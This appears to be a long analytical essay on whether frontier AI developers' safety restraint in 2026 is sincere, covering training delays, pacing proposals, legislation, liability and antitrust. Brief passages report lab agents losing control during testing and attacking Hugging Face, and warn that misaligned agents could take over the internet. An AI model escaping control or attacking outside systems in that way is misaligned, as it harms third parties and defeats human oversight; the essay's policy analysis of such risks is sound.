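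Current customers lost nothing from the delay. Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, and the newest were only three weeks old. The cost is in future sales and can only be guessed at. Anthropic took in about $1.3bn a week in the third quarter. If the next model would raise that by 20%, a six-week delay would cost about $1.6bn in revenue, roughly a third of what the company spent that quarter on computing power bought at short notice.

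The staff transfers may be a bigger sacrifice. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. This second group is only about 2% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, but it comes mainly from the teams that make its models more capable. If the transfers last, they will slow Anthropic long after January.

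According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), Anthropic plans to use the delay to look for security holes, set up highly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, and replace some outside software with its own. It also plans to clean up the data and practice tasks it uses for training, in the hope that its models will behave better.

Investors didn't seem to mind the six-week delay, at least on the first morning. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. If the company was worth about $1tn at the time, that added about $70bn to its value, more than forty times the illustrative loss of revenue. The delay may not have caused the rise, because rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI.

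### Why six weeks may buy only two or three days

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial". The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland and his colleagues think the estimate is slightly too low. Both assessments can be right because they measure different things.

Amodei is measuring Anthropic's position in the race. If its closest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up half of the lead. Lifland is measuring when AI becomes dangerous, which depends on research that Anthropic hasn't stopped. Its researchers can still use their current models and run smaller experiments, which Amodei says will make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

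A simplified calculation, which is not the AI Futures Project's, shows how a six-week delay in getting a model can set research back by only a few days. Suppose the next model would make Anthropic's research 6% faster. Getting it 42 days late then sets Anthropic back by 6% of 42 days of research, or about two and a half days. If the model would make research 50% faster, the setback would be three weeks. If another company was going to reach the dangerous capabilities first, Anthropic's delay wouldn't change the date when they were first reached.

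So a delay can be expensive for the company but barely slow the danger. The case for this delay depends on what Anthropic does with the time. If it starts training in January with a model that is much harder to steal, the delay will have been useful even if it moved the date by only three days.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic would otherwise have trained in November. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would spend the gap on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would expose a deception that blatant. That is somewhat reassuring, but the gap could be convenient for Anthropic without any deception. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who CyberScoop says come from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, would be better placed to check when the training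 run was originally due.

### A shorter wait with a larger effect

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on more capable models, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. This wait is shorter than the six-week delay but could have a larger effect because it applies to every new frontier model.

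Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the wait the whole time AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they aren't independent.

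The delays add up over several generations of models, so a two-week wait can postpone superintelligence by more than five weeks. The effect isn't larger because researchers keep using the previous model while they wait, and it is only slightly worse. A rival that doesn't wait could use its newest model from the first day, and Anthropic can end the experiment if that starts to put it at a disadvantage.

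### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's most public loss of business came from a dispute over how customers use Claude, not how fast the company builds it. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic already did defence work under a contract worth up to $200m, but it refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Officials had threatened to punish a refusal, so the company knew roughly what it was risking.

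After Trump ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic in February, the department also designated it a "supply-chain risk". That label can stop defence contractors from using a supplier's products in their military work, so Anthropic risked losing far more business than the contract.

Courts have disagreed about the designation. According to Nolan, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation. By late October, Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

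The contract was worth little more than one day of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The wider damage is harder to measure. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, told a court in March that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. He had reason to choose a high figure, because he was supporting a request for a court order that depended on showing serious harm. Anthropic went on to take in $33.3bn in the first nine months of the year, so any loss was small compared with its very fast growth. But the dispute could still cost it sales, and Anthropic warned investors in October that customers might also demand extra protection in their contracts.

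Rivals could take advantage, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. OpenAI said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but critics doubted that the wording was as strict. Altman later admitted that the deal had looked opportunistic.

Anthropic did benefit in some ways. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend, and employees at rival companies publicly supported the company's position. But Anthropic could hardly have counted on these benefits, and the government responded by treating it unfavourably.

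### What OpenAI has said and done about pacing

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for a slowdown. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common, and Altman reposted the essay. Mink, in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, points out that the essay came days after OpenAI launched Astra with confident claims about the model's alignment. A company that has just released its best model loses relatively little by asking everyone to slow down.

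On November 30, the same day as Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had already paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports their statement and notes that the two men named no outside verifier.

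Rivals were free to benefit from OpenAI's pause, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October. If the pause covered all of OpenAI's top models, OpenAI may have given up more than Anthropic did by delaying one training run. But the pause is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint than Anthropic's delay, because it came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Carrying on as before would have been hard to defend in court, whatever OpenAI's leaders thought about safety.

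In October, Altman took employees through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*. The article predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to get every developer to agree. On November 22, Pachocki proposed limits that no developer would cross until people could monitor AI systems better.

He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). OpenAI reports its logarithm, and lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, the scores correspond to giving the right token a typical probability of about 37%, 47% and 50%.

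OpenAI gives up nothing under the proposal until others accept it, and a crude version would hurt Anthropic first. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers its score. Suppose both companies' models give the same word a 25% chance. If OpenAI treats the word as one token, its score is 1.39. If Anthropic splits the word into two tokens with a 50% chance each, its score is 0.69. That would put Anthropic at Pachocki's danger level even though the two models are equally good. Pachocki himself lists comparing labs as a difficulty, so we need not assume he chose the measure to harm a rival.

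Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 that each company also tests on its own private code. He added that developers could get around a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. GPT-4o and o1, for example, have nearly the same pretraining score, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

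In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say they would welcome a limit on pre-training perplexity if a reasonable outsider judged whether companies were keeping to it. But they warn that if companies keep inventing better training methods while they wait, they can catch up very quickly once they start again, a problem that also applies to Anthropic's delay.

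OpenAI also delayed the wider release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the US government's request, first offering it only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI used the time for further testing, but wrote that this kind of government process shouldn't become "the long-term default". The delay is evidence that OpenAI cooperated with the government, but hardly evidence that it wanted to give up sales.

### What Google, Meta and Microsoft have held back

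Google's caution about chatbots before 2022 may have cost it more than restraint has cost any other AI company so far. Two of its researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, built an early chatbot called Meena and wanted to release it to the public. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives refused, saying at least once that it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two left in 2021 to found Character.AI. A year later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and Google spent the next few years trying to catch up. In 2024 it agreed to a deal worth about $2.7bn that brought Shazeer back, according to the Journal.

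Google also had selfish reasons to wait. A chatbot that invented facts could embarrass a company people trusted for search results, and one that answered questions directly could reduce the number of ads they saw. Its executives mentioned the risk to its reputation in 2022. Google stopped holding back within months of a rival's success.

Google has also turned down some military work. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, it decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, when its leaders wrote of a global competition for AI leadership. Anthropic's refusal has lasted less than a year, so it is too early to say whether it will last longer than Google's promise did.

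The other companies' best-known cases mostly involve products that mattered less to them.

| Withheld product | What the company did | Who else could supply it? | What did restraint cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2**, a text generator (OpenAI, 2019) | Held back the full model for nine months | Two graduates published a copy after six months | Little, since OpenAI had no products to sell |
| **Voicebox**, which imitates voices (Meta, 2023) | Published the research but not the model | Start-ups already sold voice cloning | Little, since Meta earns its money from advertising |
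| **Voice Engine**, which copies a voice from 15 seconds of speech (OpenAI, 2024) | Let a small group of partners try it | The same start-ups | Some sales in a growing market |
| **VASA-1**, which makes a photograph appear to talk (Microsoft, 2024) | Published the research without a product or demonstration | Other companies sold talking avatars | Little, since it was a research project |

These decisions were probably sensible, since a tool for impersonating people could do damage and holding it back at least avoided adding another to the supply. But none of them tested whether the company would sacrifice its main business for safety.

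Microsoft gave up possible future sales in June 2020, when it said it wouldn't sell facial recognition to American police departments until a national law governed its use. It wasn't selling the technology to them at the time. Amazon and IBM had announced their own limits earlier that week, so Microsoft had little reason to fear losing the business to them. Smaller specialists such as Clearview AI kept selling to the police.

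Companies sometimes withhold work to protect their lead. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some research papers on generative AI by six months, partly to keep rivals from using them. Meta's leaders have said that safety may require them to be more careful about which models people can download. That may be true, but a model is also easier to charge for if nobody can download it.

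### Why motives are hard to infer

A company that cares about safety and one that only wants to look careful will often make the same choice. If Amodei is right about the race to the top, good practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, so restraint should benefit even a sincere company. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the short term, and sometimes doesn't. He adds that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious.

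Restraint can also help a company influence the law. CyberScoop reports that the House Democratic leader had named AI regulation a top priority for the party's new majority, which takes over in January. A developer that has already slowed down is well placed to ask Congress to slow its rivals, especially if the law copies what that developer already does. But Amodei has also asked for rules that would restrict Anthropic, including a much longer wait than the company's own 14 days.

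A shortage of computing power is another possible motive. Postponing a large training run frees chips to serve customers, and Anthropic's $5.0bn of short-notice purchases suggest that it needed them. The November delay may therefore have been a smaller sacrifice than it looks. A shortage explains the staff transfers less well, because a company that was only waiting for chips would want its pretraining experts ready when the chips arrived.

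The Pentagon dispute is the hardest case to explain as self-interest. Anthropic had been clearly warned of the penalty, a rival was ready to take its place, and refusing saved it no computing power. Its leaders may have expected some goodwill from staff and the public, but a company that cared only about revenue would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms. The refusal shows that Anthropic will sometimes risk a lot of money for a principle, but not that it will give up the lead, since it could keep developing its models just as fast.

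The pretraining delay could provide better evidence on that in January. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if security and alignment haven't improved enough. If a rival has pulled ahead by then and Anthropic still waits, publicity or a shortage of chips won't explain the delay very convincingly. If Anthropic starts pretraining on schedule, outsiders will have to rely on the embedded evaluators to tell them whether it had finished the safety work.

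## Would rules binding every developer remove the conflict?

A developer that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, but it wouldn't if a rule slowed them all down. In the invented example of an early release, $8bn of the developer's $10bn in earnings came from rivals. If every developer had to wait three months, none could win that $8bn. Each would give up the other $2bn and save the $1bn it expected to pay for an accident. Waiting would therefore cost each developer about $1bn, compared with $9bn if it waited alone.

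A company's response to a shared rule can therefore test its claim that rivals force it to hurry. If the claim is true, the company should resist the rule far less than it resists slowing down alone, and if it also believes its own warnings, it should campaign for the rule. A leading company may still object that some rules let rivals catch up. A ceiling on capability would do so by stopping the leader's progress until the others reached the same level, whereas a fixed waiting period would keep companies in the same order.

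### What the companies did about state laws

California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), proposed in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100m to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, and the state's attorney general could have sued them over a disaster. The table lists the companies' positions on this bill and three later measures.

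| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047**, California, 2024 | Sought changes, then gave cautious support | Opposed it | Opposed it |
| **SB 53**, California, 2025 | Endorsed it | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Their trade groups opposed it |
| **RAISE Act**, New York, 2025 | Welcomed the signed version | Welcomed the signed version | Their trade groups opposed it |
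| **Ten-year freeze on state AI laws**, Congress, 2025 | Opposed it | Had already asked for federal relief from state laws | Reportedly lobbied for it |

OpenAI warned in August 2024 that California's SB 1047 might slow progress, and said such rules should come from Congress. A year earlier, Altman had asked a Senate committee for an agency to license the most capable models. Preferring one federal rule to fifty state ones is reasonable, but Congress had no comparable bill close to a vote, so in practice OpenAI was opposing the only binding rule available.

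Anthropic first asked for narrower enforcement and got some of the changes it wanted. It then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, says Anthropic waffled. That is fair, though Anthropic's main rivals opposed the bill outright. Musk supported it, though it would have covered xAI. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

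A year later, he signed a weaker law, SB 53. It makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It doesn't require outside audits or let the state stop a model. The largest fine is $1m per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter. New York Governor Kathy Hochul also negotiated a weaker version of the RAISE Act before signing it in December 2025. The changes brought it close to California's law and cut the largest fine from $30m to $3m.

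The companies' support grew as the bills got weaker. Anthropic and OpenAI already published safety frameworks, so SB 53 mostly required them to continue. The law still has some value, because a developer can no longer quietly stop publishing its framework when a rival does less. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice. The framework covers loss of control and harmful manipulation as well as weapons and hacking.

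### Campaign money and the fight over federal law

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to agree. Amodei publicly called the freeze "too blunt". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Amodei's position has since become stricter. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reports that in 2025 he proposed a national transparency standard that could replace state laws. In November 2026, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes with approval, he wrote that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

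Much more money has gone into elections. Super PACs are groups that can spend unlimited sums on American campaigns if they don't coordinate with the candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, launched in August 2025 with more than $100m in pledges. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was one of its main backers, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25m that year. Meta committed $65m to its own super PACs. Anthropic gave $20m in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

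*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the super PACs backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz as trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Leading the Future says it wants a single national framework. Their main target was Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) tracked the spending, and *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the results. Leading the Future and Public First together spent $50.7m in the primaries, of which $21.3m (42%) went on supporting or opposing Bores, who lost in June.

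The networks spent much less on contested races in the general election, which had received only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending by late October. Most of the Republicans they backed then lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Republicans lost both houses of Congress, so many of these candidates would probably have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements.

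Anthropic passes the test best, although it had doubts about the strictest state bill and later drafted a federal one that critics thought too weak. Google and Meta showed little sign in this period of wanting binding rules. OpenAI is harder to judge. It has repeatedly asked for federal regulation, and the donations by its president, Brockman, were his own, but they helped fund a campaign against the legislator who wrote a law that OpenAI had publicly welcomed.

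### Do large companies want rules that hurt small ones?

A company may also support regulation because it can afford to comply and its smaller competitors can't. If following a rule costs $10m a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.015% of its annualized revenue, while a start-up with $100m in annual revenue would pay 10%. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that critics claim both companies' recent proposals are partly meant to protect them from smaller rivals.

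The record on state laws doesn't fit this explanation very well. SB 1047 applied only to extremely expensive models, and SB 53 puts its main duties on companies with revenue above $500m, so both spared nearly all start-ups. If OpenAI, Google and Meta had wanted to use regulation against small competitors, they could have supported SB 1047 and asked for a lower threshold, but they opposed it. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 also placed heavier duties on larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

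A more plausible worry is that each large company will support rules that match what it already does. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, so it would lose little from a law requiring them, while a rival without them would have to let outsiders into its offices. The rule could still be good, but a company's support for a rule is most convincing when the rule would force that company to change.

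### Making developers pay for harm

Liability makes a developer pay for more of the harm it causes, which gives it a financial reason to be more careful. The share it pays depends on the kind of liability. Under a fault-based rule, which Amodei prefers, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays even if it was careful.

A fault-based rule has a weakness in a race because courts often judge reasonable care partly by what others in the industry do. If every developer tests its agents without monitoring them, each can argue that it was as careful as its competitors. Courts can reject this defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Most tug owners didn't supply radios either, but the court held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be less careful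 than it should be.

Even strict liability leaves the two problems in the invented example. The company can't pay more than it has, and it still gains by taking business from rivals. Law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial answer to the first problem: make developers pay extra after small accidents that could have been far worse. Suppose an accident did $10m of damage, but running the system had also carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing $1tn. A court could add $100m to the damages for that risk. The developer would then have a reason to guard against disasters too big for it to pay for, though judges would have to estimate probabilities on which experts disagree widely.

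### Licences and mandatory tests

A licence or mandatory test sets a minimum safety standard that no company can undercut to win customers. Suppose a thorough test would cut the chance of the $1tn accident in the example from 1% to 0.2%. Society's expected loss would fall by $8bn, but the developer's would fall by only $0.8bn because it never pays more than $100bn. If the test cost $2bn, including lost sales, the developer would skip it even though the benefit to society would be four times the cost.

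The test also turns the early release from a $5bn loss for society into a $3bn gain, before subtracting the cost of the test. Such a rule can therefore protect the public without stopping the product.

But a minimum standard gives developers no reason to exceed it, and tests find only the dangers that somebody thought to look for. When testing happens also matters. A licence required only for public release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the model that drove it was for internal research.

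### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators make promises easier to check. In the 2013 race model, a careful team does much better if its rival can see and believe its commitment, and evaluators could give real developers that advantage. Evaluators would also make it harder to keep incidents quiet, as OpenAI did with most cases where it lost control of agents during testing.

Evaluators don't directly change how much a developer profits from rushing, and they may lack the power to stop it. Amodei compares them with the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but those supervisors have a mixed record. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had noticed serious problems but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. Evaluators whom a developer chooses and can dismiss are in a weaker position than bank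 supervisors.

### Limits on speed

Speed limits reduce the benefit of finishing a model early. A company that can immediately use its new model to build the next one may turn a two-week lead into a larger one. If every company must wait 60 days first, the leader still starts two weeks earlier, but it gains much less from each generation of models. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days.

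Such a limit doesn't change the competition for customers or make any existing model safer. It is also hard to write, as the dispute over Pachocki's perplexity measure showed. A company limited on one measure will put its effort into whatever the rule doesn't measure.

How strict a rule is matters as much as how many developers it binds. In Gan's model, the three labs still run a 6% risk of catastrophe when they choose their pace together, because they count only their own commercial stakes. A rule that imposed that pace would end the competitive part of the problem but leave everyone else with a risk they might never accept, so someone who counts the public's losses has to set the limit.

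### The proposals to pace the frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case a slowdown became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

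Amodei turned the idea into a three-step plan in September. First, every frontier developer would accept embedded evaluators, who would check training methods as well as finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that these could be verified. Amodei says the steps needn't happen strictly in that order.

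Altman agreed within a day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's evaluators. Musk wrote only "Dario is right" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*), which commits xAI to nothing. Two days later Altman welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The same article reports that OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before any training run it expects to increase capability significantly.

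On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets the accord as making industry self-regulation the official response to the summer's failures. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

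The accord covers all the leading American developers, and they accepted it more willingly than any state law. But it is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, so it doesn't protect a company that keeps it from one that doesn't. The White House has since given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. If they all do, the accord will have achieved more than its wording suggests.

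In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also prevent AI from fully taking over its own development and slow progress across the frontier. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also praised commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. These two positions can be compatible, but a law would have to specify where competition should stop.

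### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal proposals as they stood on December 4. None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main sponsors** | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
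| **Stage** | Revised bill | Introduced | Discussion draft |
| **Who tests models?** | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **What must a model meet?** | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government standards, for internal use as well as release |
| **Direct limits on the pace of development?** | No | No | The regulator may set them |

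The SAFE AI Act would change developers' incentives the most. It would make them liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also create powers to limit growth in capabilities and to require a set level of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

None of the bills would override stronger state laws, which is a large change in six months. A June draft from Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte hasn't formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act.

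It is uncertain whether any of them will pass. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats take control of both houses in January and seem more eager to act, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House may be unreceptive.

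### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Without legislation from Congress, developers who sign a contract to slow down together risk breaking American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains how the ban might apply to such a contract.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the reasons for them. One is an agreement to limit output, such as two oil companies promising to pump less. A joint pause would be an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might treat it the same way.

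The risk depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. Felstead considers several versions:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little reason to expect rivals to follow.
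- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, although one company's failed test still stops another's work.
- If the companies sign a formal pact, the risk is greatest, because the promises, checks and penalties that make a pact effective also prove that an agreement exists.

Courts may not accept safety as a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an argument by an engineers' association that competing on price would endanger the public. Judges might treat catastrophic risks to outsiders differently, but a company that wrongly counted on this could have to pay three times the damage it caused. Even if the federal government chose not to sue, state attorneys general and private customers still could.

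In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's request for a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Several executives can say they favour the same thing without having agreed to do it, but a lawsuit like this could make the companies' lawyers nervous about further talks between them.

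### What governments could permit

Regulators could start by publishing guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation they would accept. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into rules for cooperation between competitors. Companies can already ask either agency to review a particular plan, but an answer often takes months, according to Just Security. Companies have even less certainty in Europe, because the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

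Congress could go further with a narrow exemption, which Lawfare suggests modeling on the one that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would do something similar for AI developers that share information about threats. That would help developers warn each other about a dangerous fault, but it wouldn't let them agree to slow down.

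People disagree about whether the companies need an antitrust exemption. Evan Miller, a competition lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

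The suspicion is reasonable because, in Gan's model, the labs are better off when they slow down together, so wanting a pact doesn't prove that they want to serve the public. Meetings about a pact could also help them keep prices high or divide up customers. Sharing test results and writing common standards probably needs only clear guidance. A joint limit on training needs more than that, and Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to order developers to stop at set thresholds. Developers wouldn't be conspiring by obeying a law, and the law would also bind a company that refused to sign the pact.

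### Would the rules stop at the border?

An American law can't control what developers in China do at home. If Chinese models are six months to a year behind, the 126-day delay estimated by Gould and Bostock would use up between a third and two-thirds of the American lead, unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

That is a serious drawback, but it is a reason to limit how long a rule delays everyone, not to reject rules altogether. Mandatory testing and monitoring would use up much less of the lead than a long delay. Countries can also set conditions for selling in their markets, as the European Union does for general-purpose models made elsewhere, though this won't stop people from downloading a model and running it themselves. Amodei supports three bills to tighten controls on advanced chips, which would help preserve the lead while American companies take more care. The United States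 and China have also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which gives the two governments some practice in cooperating, though it falls far short of a joint limit on the pace of development.

### Slow regulators and lost cures

Binding rules may take effect too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply until 18 months after it passes, which would be July 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027. Amodei warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet. The bill's emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately, and that power may be more important than the rest of the bill.

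A regulator can also grow too close to the companies it supervises, as critics said of the FAA and Boeing. AI makes this more likely, because the government needs to hire experts whom developers can pay far more. Leaving states free to pass stronger laws provides some protection, since a company would then have to influence several governments. Keeping developers liable for harm also helps. Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect a developer from lawsuits. Courts could then hold a developer liable for a dangerous model even if the regulator had approved it.

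The opposite danger is that regulators will be too cautious, and people will die waiting for useful products. Medicine provides examples of both mistakes. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. But the same agency didn't approve propranolol for high blood pressure until 1976, years after British doctors had started using it. An official who approves a deadly product will probably face a public inquiry, but hardly anyone can name the patients who died because a good one came late.

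For AI, the harm caused by delay depends on what the rule covers. If developers have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build its successor, hospitals can still use existing models and drug companies can still run specialised ones. A law could also let medical researchers use a new model under supervision while testers finish their work. Even so, if general-purpose models turn out to be the quickest way to find new treatments, any rule that slows all of them will delay some cures. Regulators should then have to publish the expected harm from a delay along with the risk it is meant to reduce, so that people can challenge unnecessary delays as well as reckless releases.
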